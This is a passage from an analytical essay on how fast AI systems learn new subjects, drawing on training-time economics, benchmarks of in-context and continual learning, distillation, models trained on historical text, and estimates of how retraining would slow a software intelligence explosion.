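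Children also learn from what they see and touch. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have through text. But most of that visual data is highly repetitive, and people blind from birth learn language and science without it. Evolution has probably done more to close the gap, by giving babies brains already good at learning.

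Whatever the reason, people are far more sample-efficient than today's models, which means that they learn more from each example. Machines make up for this with speed:

learning time = examples needed ÷ examples processed per second

DeepSeek-V3 needed about 25,000 times as much text as the adult, but its 2,048 chips processed text more than five million times as fast. It therefore finished pretraining in under two months, about 200 times faster than a 32-year upbringing.

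A machine's speed advantage disappears when there aren't enough examples. A medical student can learn to recognise a rash from a few photographs. If a machine needs 10,000 photographs, and only 300 people have ever had the disease, a faster chip won't help. Poor sample efficiency adds little to a machine's learning time when a large collection of examples already exists, but much more when somebody has to gather each new one by running an experiment or waiting for a patient.

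### Why training still takes months

If Colossus 2 can do a childhood's worth of calculation in minutes, developers could train models in a day, and in a sense they can. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 more than 20 times a month. Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026, or less than a day per run. By most outside estimates, the original training run took about three months in 2022.

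But developers have used the extra power to train bigger models instead of finishing sooner. Epoch AI found that the time spent training leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It calculated that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods.

A simple version of the calculation goes like this. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing as it did the year before. An hour of training at the same cost therefore achieves about 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times as much each year. A training run that lasts *T* years and must end on a fixed date uses chips and methods that are *T* years old by then, so what it achieves is proportional to

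*T* ÷ 4.05^*T*

This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). A three-month run achieves about two thirds as much, and a two-year run less than half. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around 2027 if current trends continue.

The length of a training run depends largely on how fast the technology is improving, so it is a poor measure of how long a subject takes to learn. Faster improvement would shorten the ideal run, to about five months if chips and methods together improved tenfold a year. The pace has surprised forecasters before. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra had expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

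Several months is still a long time in a fast takeoff, so it matters how often developers have to repeat a full training run.

### From 8% to 74% on a very hard exam

The length of a training run doesn't show how much a machine has mastered by the end. Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025 to measure this at the edge of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI collected about 2,500 questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects, from classics to organic chemistry. The best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The rise took 22 months, about as long as a master's degree.

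The two scores are not quite comparable. The organisers had thrown out questions that leading models could already answer, which lowered the first scores, and Claude Fable 5.2 used tools that the earlier models didn't have. Some of the official answers were also wrong. But most of the improvement is real. The organisers have since published a refined set of 1,000 questions, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in October 2026, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 68% of those correctly.

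It was also broad. About 41% of the original questions are mathematical, so a model that answered only those correctly would score at most 41%. To reach 74%, it must also answer more than half of the other questions correctly. This counts against the prediction on Wyclif's Dust that AI will master fields one at a time. Pretraining covers all the written subjects at once, so a better model tends to be better at most of them.

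The exam is still easier than a job, because every question on it has a short answer that somebody already knew. Phan and colleagues warned that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research. A score of 74% is therefore evidence that models have learned much of the written knowledge that expert mastery depends on, but weaker evidence of mastery itself.

### Preschoolers and high-schoolers

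People often describe AI progress in school grades. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high schooler. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Taken literally, his comparisons mean that AI went from about age four to about seventeen in four years, a little over three times the human pace. At that pace, it would reach 28, a typical age for finishing a doctorate, in the second half of 2026.

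Aschenbrenner admitted that the analogy is highly imperfect. One problem is that the three models are separate networks, not one pupil moving up through school. OpenAI spent the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4 building larger computers and finding better methods. Each network did its learning within months, and GPT-4 presumably passed GPT-2's level quite early in its training. Anyone who uses the grades to judge how fast a machine learns will greatly underestimate its speed.

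School grades also imply that a model at one level has mastered everything below it, which is untrue of systems that can win Olympiad medals but can't yet tell the time. So calling a model "PhD-level" tells us very little about which parts of a scientist's job it could take over. The grades do show how much better each model was than the last, and Aschenbrenner's comparison has held up fairly well as a rough guide to where the trend was heading.

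### Fields where practice doesn't help

Some professionals practise for decades without getting much better. Sotala explains why in a review of research on expertise. People become experts by building up mental representations, which let them recognise a situation and know what to expect from it. To improve these representations, they need feedback as well as practice. Without feedback, they can repeat the same mistakes for years.

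In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their members performed well. Weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and physicists did, while court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts did not. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right, whereas an intelligence analyst faces a new situation each time and may never learn whether a judgment was correct.

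The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether to trust experts' intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The field must be regular enough that the available clues predict what happens, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. They judged that medicine and firefighting are fairly regular, while the prices of individual shares and long-term political events are almost impossible to predict.

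In a field where the available clues don't predict outcomes, more data and faster chips won't make a machine good at the job. It could still match trained specialists quickly, because they aren't good at it either. For example, a model that has read enough stockbrokers' reports can write another one, and its picks may do no worse than theirs.

But a field that looks hopeless to people may contain clues they have missed. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Sotala notes that software has predicted people's private traits from the pages they "liked" on Facebook, using connections no human expert would have thought of. Introducing feedback can also help. In the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, volunteers predicted political events and received scores for accuracy. The best of them reportedly beat professional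 intelligence analysts with access to secret information. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away.

Slow feedback is a separate problem, and Cegłowski's argument is strongest here. Suppose the results of a decision take five years to appear, as they may with a school reform or a cancer drug. A machine could study thousands of past decisions in an afternoon, because their results are already known. It could also try a thousand new ones at once. But if it needs ten rounds of trial and error, each building on the results of the last, it will take fifty years, as a person would.

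## Can a trained machine master a new subject quickly, and must its successor start again?

Steven Byrnes expects AI to become more brain-like, and he uses cryptocurrency to illustrate how fast such AI might learn. He imagines a machine equivalent to a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all thinking very fast and sharing what they learn. Its training included nothing about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading about the subject and its prerequisites and trying out the code, it understands cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

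This machine still learns every layer, but it has learned some of them already. It can read, program and do mathematics far better than people, and Byrnes assumes that it does months or years of thinking in a day. In that time, a capable person might learn the necessary cryptography, computer networking and economics from books.

One reader objected that at some point a machine has to run experiments and collect its own data. Byrnes agreed that an AI can't know what it has had no way to find out. This limit hardly matters for cryptocurrency, because the papers and the code already exist.

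Another reader saw no real difference between an AI that picks up a new skill and one that runs a research project to train the skill into a model. Byrnes replied with the example of running a restaurant, which a person learns on the job. Developers of a language model would probably collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. This can be slow and expensive, and it may be impossible if nobody kept the records.

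### Frozen weights

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights before they release it, whereas a brain keeps changing its connections for life and AlphaZero kept changing its weights through millions of games. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes argues that this difference is why a language model couldn't do what his imagined machine does. He says no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the twenty years in between. He also says that a model given an enormous textbook on a completely new science, with no change to its weights, would "absolutely not" be able to understand the field, criticise it and build on it.

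Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment. One network learns to play the video game Breakout through a million rounds of practice, and a second network learns to predict the first one's moves. Developers then freeze the second network's weights. It may imitate the first network well at any particular stage, but to imitate the first network's improvement, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes accepts that a frozen model can imitate a few steps of learning, but he doubts that it can imitate years of learning.

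Some of Byrnes's readers thought he was defining learning too narrowly. One pointed out that a model with a database could keep recording facts and using them, until the database held the equivalent of a thousand unwritten textbooks. Byrnes answered that real continual learning, as he uses the term, must also give the learner new ways of thinking. Another reader suggested letting a model work something out from its input and then training it on the result. Byrnes didn't rule this out, but noted that the learning would then come from changing the weights. His argument is therefore about models with frozen weights, and developers can resume training a model whenever they like.

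### One grammar book

In-context learning is the quickest way for a trained model to use new information. The user puts the material in the model's input, and the weights stay the same. As a transformer processes each fragment of text, it compares that fragment with the earlier ones and draws on those that seem relevant. The weights determine how it compares them, but the material can be entirely new. The model can use the material immediately but loses it once the user clears the input, which also has a maximum length.

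Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, appears almost nowhere on the web, so a model can hardly have learned it in pretraining. In 2024 researchers gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 375 translated sentences, and asked them to translate. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports the scores for translation from English. The first system scored 45.8 on a 0-to-100 scale that measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take the entire book as input, scored 59.1, slightly better than a person who had studied the same materials.

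However, a grammar book contains translated examples as well as explanations. Seth Aycock and colleagues found that models rely on the examples and make little use of the explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) tries to change this by rewarding models for using reference materials well. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested models on Manchu, a nearly extinct language of northeast China, and found that excerpts from grammar books also did little to improve translations, though they helped in a few cases.

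*Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) ran a cleaner test. It created new languages by enciphering French and Latin, then gave models grammatical explanations with or without examples. The models learned from the explanations, but less well as the grammar became more complicated. The Kalamang score therefore shows that a model can start translating a new language within minutes, but not that it has learned the grammar as a linguist would.

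### Fictional laws and drone manuals

Experts often have to apply unfamiliar rules exactly. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists prepare 500 sets of material that models were unlikely to have seen, including the legal system of a fictional country, a new programming language and the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The sets came with 1,899 tasks in total. Given the material, the best of ten leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the ten averaged 17.2%. A model without the material solved fewer than 1%.

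Each task had about 17 criteria on average, and an answer counted only if it met all of them. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time would solve only about a quarter of such tasks, if its mistakes were independent. A model that scored 23.7% could therefore have learned most of the material, though following only 92% of the safety rules would still be dangerous when operating a drone.

In one drone task, a user wanted to send hazardous goods in gusty wind and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But the alternative it proposed left out the required airspace request and didn't specify which drone should go where.

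Models did best when they could look up a rule and apply it. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on regulations, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical systems. When models had to infer a law from data or work in a simulated environment, they solved 11.8% of the tasks on average. Scores also fell as the material got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest.

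Models were usually given the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material supplied. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use such material, and they did little better than providing the full text. The best result reported by October 2026 was 28.1%, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026). That result came from GPT-5.1, which was nearly a year old by then, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

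Models can also get better at this kind of learning. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on altered versions of public documents, so that it had to rely on the text it was given. Its score on tasks based on public documents rose from 9.0% to 14.1%. It improved more on fictional material, which was unlike its training documents, so practice at learning one set of rules evidently helped with others.

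### Learning on the job

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems, like new employees, learn things on the job that aren't in any manual. It used sequences of related problems in six fields. In one task, a system answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The database's tables had cryptic names, and it listed the prices of electronics in cents and other prices in dollars. A system that worked this out early could answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changed, and some of what the system had learned was no longer true.

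To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting afresh on every problem. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

This is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieved. Education researchers use the same measure for students' progress. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its input. Special memory systems generally did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gained 20.1% and cost $18.40 per run, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% and cost $62.80.

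In the database task, systems often kept relying on an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong. In another task, comparing medical studies, no system learned much, apparently because of misleading correlations. Each sequence had only tens of problems, so longer sequences might produce more learning, or more confusion. The researchers also didn't test any method that changes a model's weights.

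Notes may still be enough for much ordinary work. *When Memories Get Good* describes a task that uses 500,000 fragments of input and leaves 1,000 fragments of notes. The notes from 500 such tasks would take up only as much room as the input to one. But the essay also acknowledges that notes only give a model information, and predicts that the model itself will become more intelligent only when developers train the next generation.

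### Putting a subject into the weights

Developers can also continue training a finished model on texts about a new subject. This works like pretraining and changes the weights permanently, but the model may learn the sentences without being able to use the information in them. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then say what Hawthorne composed, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. A model can easily answer both questions when the sentence is in its input.

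Repeating new material in different forms helps a model learn it. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues took 265 articles and stories, totaling 1.3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Further training on the texts themselves didn't improve a model's answers to questions about them. The researchers then had another model write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text were related. That is 350 pages of notes for every page of text, far more than a student could write. After training on these notes, the first model's accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%.

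Training on a new subject can also damage old knowledge, because a network uses the same weights for many subjects. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, in the publication Transformer, compares this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of cells and the neocortex changes gradually. A language model has no equivalent of the hippocampus. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material into the new training data.

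Further training doesn't always make a model forget what it knew. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) trained models further in clinical medicine and tested them on general knowledge, common sense and arithmetic in German. It found no catastrophic forgetting, and several models improved slightly. On medical multiple-choice questions, the models typically approached their final level after about 3.5 billion fragments of text. DeepSeek-V3 processed that much in about 20 minutes of pretraining.

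A day may therefore be long enough to train a model on a new subject, if there is enough text and the model already has the prerequisites. The clinical models had presumably learned much of their medicine in pretraining, and multiple-choice questions are much easier than treating patients. For a subject with only one textbook, developers would first have to produce practice material.

Several newer methods do this more efficiently. *Cartridges* (2025) has a model generate conversations about a long text and uses them to train a compact memory that the model can load instead of the text. *SIEVE* (2026) divides material such as the Kalamang grammar into single rules, groups of words and example sentences, and trains the knowledge into the model's weights. Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network that reads a document and almost immediately produces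 a small set of extra weights.

These methods can make a model retain what was in a document, but continual learning also requires each lesson to support the next over a long period. Byrnes doesn't think Doc-to-LoRA counts as continual learning. The Kalamang tests can't show whether he is right, because they involve only one subject and one book.

### Python for a model from 1930

The models in all these tests had learned from the modern web, so they already had most of the prerequisites. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, removed many of these by training a model, talkie, on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion fragments of text, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. It should know arithmetic, algebra and some logic, but nothing about digital computers. They tested whether it could write programs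 in Python, which dates from 1991.

The test, HumanEval, describes what a short program should do and checks whether the answer works. The researchers put several randomly chosen Python programs in talkie's input as examples, gave it 100 attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This standard is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass 63% of the time.

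The researchers tested models of several sizes trained on old text and compared each with a model of the same design trained on the modern web, including its computer code. The models trained on old text did far worse, but they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a slight variation on one of the examples.

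Talkie's most impressive solution was a program to decode a cipher. It was given an example program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it copied that program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse operations, which is plausible, since books from before 1931 contain both algebra and ciphers. However, a one-character change could also succeed by luck in 100 attempts.

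The experiment shows that a few examples didn't make up for the missing layers, at least in a model of this size, but it doesn't show which layers were missing. The twins had seen a great deal of Python, so they had more practice as well as more background knowledge. A third model, trained on modern text about computers with all the code removed, would help separate the effects of practice and background. The test also didn't explain to talkie what a program is, which a person from 1930 would surely want to know.

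The comparison had other problems. The scans of old books contained many errors, which may have made talkie perform worse. Talkie's answers also included the fact that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, so some later text had got into its training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion fragments of historical text are available, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Giving such a model a Python textbook in its input would come closer to testing Byrnes's claim.

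### Skills that don't fit together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) shows that skills a machine learns separately can work badly together, so its owners may not be able to build a library of skills and combine them at will. Without changing a model's weights, the researchers trained a block of 20 artificial input fragments for each skill. When placed in front of an ordinary input, the block made the model carry out a particular operation. One block moved the digits of a number to the left, so that 26647378 became 66473782. Another swapped neighbouring digits, which turned 66473782 into 66747328. Other blocks edited a name or a total in a record.

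Nearly all the skills worked well alone. But when the researchers supplied two blocks together and asked for the final result, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 7.6%, depending on the model and the type of task. When they ran the model twice, so that it wrote down the first result and then applied the second skill to it, accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 100%.

The researchers then retrained each skill alongside a particular version of its partner. In two of the models, this raised the pairs' typical accuracy to 98.0% and 95.3%. But when they replaced the partner with another block that had learned the same operation separately, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The replacement blocks were at least 90% accurate alone, so the skills had learned to work with their particular partners rather than with any block that performed the same operation.

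Retraining a block to repair a combination could also ruin its original skill. After retraining on eight examples of a combination, a block's typical accuracy at its own task fell below 25%. It stayed near 90% or above when the retraining also included examples of that task. This is a very small-scale case of forgetting, and mixing in examples of the old task is also the remedy in larger models.

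These skills were artificial, and the models had at most seven billion weights, so the figures don't predict how well a large model would combine chemistry with law. The models also combined the new digit skills well with operations they had learned earlier and practised again while learning the new skills. A learner can therefore add a new layer to an old one if it practises them together.

The results complicate MIRI's point that skills spread easily between machines. A complete model can be copied, but if one copy has learned chemistry and another has learned law, their owners may not be able to combine the two sets of changes. They could instead train one model on both sets of lessons, or have the two models exchange written results, as people in different professions do.

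### What a successor has to relearn

A network of a new design usually has to learn all the layers of knowledge again, but it doesn't have to rediscover them. Its training text can include anything its predecessor worked out and wrote down, so it can study in weeks what may have taken years to find.

Retraining from scratch still takes time, which could slow a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software, with little or no growth in hardware. Tom Davidson tentatively estimated the delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought.

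Davidson starts from a standard economic model of technological progress, in which better AI speeds up research but new improvements also become harder to find. He asks how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. Call this number *N*. A lower *N* means faster acceleration. If *D* is the time that one doubling would take at the initial pace, the pace after *n* doublings is 2^(*n*/*N*) times the initial pace. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and together they add up to

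total time = *N* × *D* ÷ ln 2

In the mathematics, software becomes infinitely good at the end of this time. In reality it would run into some limit sooner.

Davidson's central estimate of *N* is about 5, with a range from 2 to more than 10. Retraining adds one more doubling. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers have to halve both the time they spend finding improvements, which takes five doublings, and the time they spend training. They can halve training time by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, instead of a more capable one with the same amount. If *D* is one month, the total goes from 7.2 months to 8.7, an increase of 20%. Retraining slows the fastest scenarios most, because they have the smallest *N*. If *N* were only 1, the process would take twice as long.

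His simulation gives a larger delay. It begins with an AI that can do all AI research and has just finished a 100-day training run. Half of the computing then goes into finding better methods and half into further training. In the version without retraining, all the computing goes into finding better methods, and each improvement takes effect immediately. The table shows how many months each version takes.

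| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, after a 100-day first run | Retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30 days, or two and a half times in the most extreme case. Part of this delay comes from using only half of the computing for research, and the rest comes from the size of the first run. After a 100-day first run, 60 days of further training raise the model's total effective training by only 60%. With a shorter first run, better methods make a difference sooner.

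The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI does all the research. The simulation instead assumes that a run still takes 100 days when full automation arrives. Epoch AI's formula for the best length of a training run can help us choose between these assumptions. If methods became twice as efficient every month, as Davidson roughly assumes at the start of his simulation, the best length would be about six weeks. Developers who saw the acceleration coming would therefore have a good reason to cut their runs to a length between his two cases.

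Davidson's simulation also makes progress easier for the machine than his title suggests, because new training adds to the old and the model never goes back to random weights. Ege Erdil, another researcher, made a version in which the model is retrained from scratch. But some improvements need no retraining, such as better tools, better instructions and more efficient ways of running a model. Davidson thinks large gains of this kind could still allow a very fast takeoff.

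### Handing down the layers

Developers can also train a successor faster through distillation, in which a new network learns from the output of an old one. Ordinary text shows only which word came next, but the old network can supply the probability it gave to every possible next word, so the new network learns more from each example. The old network can also supply complete worked solutions.

In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how much this can save. It used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights on reasoning problems, and the model scored 47.0% on a difficult American mathematics competition. It then trained a model of the same size on solutions written by its much larger R1 model, and that one scored 72.6%. The second model could learn by imitating good ways of reasoning that R1 had found through a great deal of trial and error.

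A developer can also keep the old weights and build on them. OpenAI did this in 2018 and 2019 with OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. Over ten months of training, its engineers changed the network and its inputs about twenty times, and each time transferred the existing weights so that the program played as well as before. They estimated that starting again after every change would have taken 40 months. They later trained a new network from random weights, using the finished design, in two months and with about a fifth of the computing used in the original run. The new version won 98% of its games against the old one. Reusing weights saved time during development but preserved the effects of earlier, worse designs.

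In Davidson's model, a method that cut the training a successor needs to about a third would have much the same effect as shortening the first run from 100 days to 30. With *N* at 4.3, the explosion would take about 16 months instead of 27. If developers could add every improvement to the existing weights with no extra training, the time would fall to nearly 8 months.

Distillation wouldn't save that much on every layer, because a successor has no teacher to imitate for anything the old model hasn't mastered. But the old model can teach it the mathematics, programming and science it has mastered, which cover most of what the successor has to learn.

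## What happens when the next layer has not been discovered yet?

At the frontier of knowledge, a successor has no older model or textbook to learn from. A machine that had absorbed everything in print could still outdo people by working faster or by combining ideas from distant fields. But combining ideas in a new way is a kind of discovery, so a machine can't get far beyond human level by study alone.

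A physics student has a syllabus, exercises that get harder in small steps, and answers at the back of the book. Pretraining compares each of a language model's predictions with the actual next word. At the frontier of research, nobody knows which intermediate results a learner needs, or whether the goal can be reached at all. Reinforcement learning works there only if the grader can verify that a new answer is right.

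Andrew Wiles spent about seven years finding a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and another year repairing it. In August 2026, Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to rebuild the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents took eleven days, and people wrote none of the mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. The job was enormous, but the agents knew that a proof existed, and mathematicians had spent three decades explaining it. The project therefore shows how fast machines can rebuild a known layer, but we can't tell from it how long the agents would have taken to find the proof without Wiles.

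### The burden of knowledge

People have to study before they can make discoveries, and the amount to study keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. If this burden is real, we would expect inventors to start later, specialise more narrowly and rely more on colleagues. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones found all three trends in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.6 or 0.7 years per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade, which would double team size in 44 years. Inventors also became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

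Longer schooling for everyone, or cheaper travel and telephone calls, could also have produced these trends. But Jones also compared fields with one another. Inventors in fields with a deeper stock of earlier knowledge worked in larger teams and specialised more, which cheaper telephone calls don't explain. Surprisingly, they were hardly any older when they started than inventors in other fields. Jones's explanation is that people will put up with only so many years of study, so in a deep field they learn a narrower part of it.

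A new layer can also lighten the burden. Jones and Bruce Weinberg found in 2011 that the share of Nobel-winning physics done by people aged 30 or younger peaked at 31% in 1923, as quantum mechanics was taking shape. Heisenberg was 23 when he published his version. Much of what older physicists knew about the atom had become irrelevant, so young people had less to catch up on.

A machine escapes most of this burden. It studies every written field within months, and its copies start at the frontier. It also doesn't need a team just to combine specialities, and some discoveries need little more than that. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson linked two groups of medical papers. The first reported that fish oil helps blood to flow. The second, which hardly ever cited the first, reported that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which numbs the fingers in the cold. Swanson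 suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil, and a small trial in 1989 gave the idea some support.

A machine can know two ideas without seeing that they belong together. Ten thousand specialities make about 50 million pairs, and most of those pairs would yield nothing useful. New ideas may also be getting harder to find, however well educated the researcher is. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A machine that didn't need years of graduate training would still face that difficulty.

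### A library that ends in 1911

Researchers can test whether a machine can make discoveries by withholding one that people have already made. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

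The choice of year makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the theory's central idea, that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, in 1907. In 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model with a complete library could read both papers, but would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and the right equations. Testing whether a machine can come up with the central idea would require a library that ends by 1906.

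*Can AI Achieve “Einstein-Style” Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an attempt with an even earlier cut-off. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900 and hoped it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. According to Hla's notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model first learned from 22 billion fragments of old text, then from physics texts. Reinforcement learning then trained it to explain why nineteenth-century physics couldn't account for certain observations. Hla prompted the model with descriptions of experiments on light, hot objects and radioactivity, and with Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating lift.

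One of its better answers was about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't make them faster, while higher-frequency light does. The model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of the photon. Usually, though, it strung together plausible phrases from old physics books and showed no grasp of how the phenomena were related.

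Even the good answer is a long way from Einstein's. In 1905 he proposed that light of frequency *f* carries energy in packets of size *hf*, where *h* is a constant that Planck had introduced. If an electron needs energy *W* to escape from the metal, the fastest electrons leave with

*hf* − *W*

This explains why frequency matters and brightness doesn't, and predicts exactly how much frequency matters, whereas "separate pulses" predicts nothing. Isaac Newton had also described light as a stream of particles two centuries earlier, so the model may have been repeating an old idea that happened to suit the question.

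Hla helped the model just by choosing the questions. In 1900 physicists had hundreds of unexplained observations, and most had dull causes. Someone who knows the next century of physics can pick out the few that mattered. The rewards can also leak modern knowledge, because anyone who grades an explanation of the photoelectric effect has to know which explanation is right.

Later text can also leak into the training data, because scanned books often carry the wrong date. Zhang reports that talkie, the model with a 1930 cut-off, could answer some questions about the 1950s. In *AInstein*, Shambhavi Mishra, Gaurav Sahu and colleagues instead use modern models and disguise the discovery as a puzzle without the field's usual terms. This avoids the shortage of old text, but a model that has read the solution many times may still recognise the puzzle.

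A clean test would need a large model, reliably dated training text and questions written by someone who doesn't know the answers. Hla's model was trained on about a twelfth as much text as talkie and less than a six-hundredth as much as DeepSeek-V3. Its failure shows that a small model trained on little text doesn't reinvent modern physics, as almost everyone would have expected.

### Can a language model jump?

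Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks larger language models would fail as well. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of reasoning, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many examples, and abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, perhaps from a single observation. Zahavy thinks language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't use abduction to jump from experience to new axioms.

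He uses general relativity as his example because so few observations conflicted with Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's weight is proportional to its resistance to being pushed, as Newton's theory assumes. The one known discrepancy was in the orbit of Mercury, and astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Deduction couldn't have helped either, because it has to start from axioms.

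Einstein found his starting point by imagining a person falling off a roof, who would feel no weight. He also imagined a closed box accelerating through empty space, where dropped objects would hit the floor together, as they do on Earth. Zahavy argues that these thought experiments rely on bodily experience that a text-only system lacks. He suggests giving AI systems interactive simulated worlds, where they could cut a lift's cable and see what happens.

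The work after the jump seems much better suited to a machine. By early 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come very close to the correct equations, but rejected what they had found because they wrongly believed it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. This mistake set Einstein back more than two years. Zahavy thinks a modern language model that started with Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and that current systems could in principle find mistaken assumptions like this one.

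Hla's experiment doesn't show whether Zahavy is right that abduction is the real obstacle. By putting the lift in the prompt, Hla made the abductive jump himself and left the model mainly with the deduction, which Zahavy thinks a modern model could do. Hla's model mostly failed at the deduction too, so it was too weak to test Zahavy's claim.

A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues supports him better. They trained a network on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, then tried to recover a law from what it had learned. They got a different law for each group of solar systems, and every one was wrong. The data were plentiful, so a shortage of observations can't explain the errors. But the network had learned only about orbits, whereas Newton already knew about falling bodies, pendulums and collisions.

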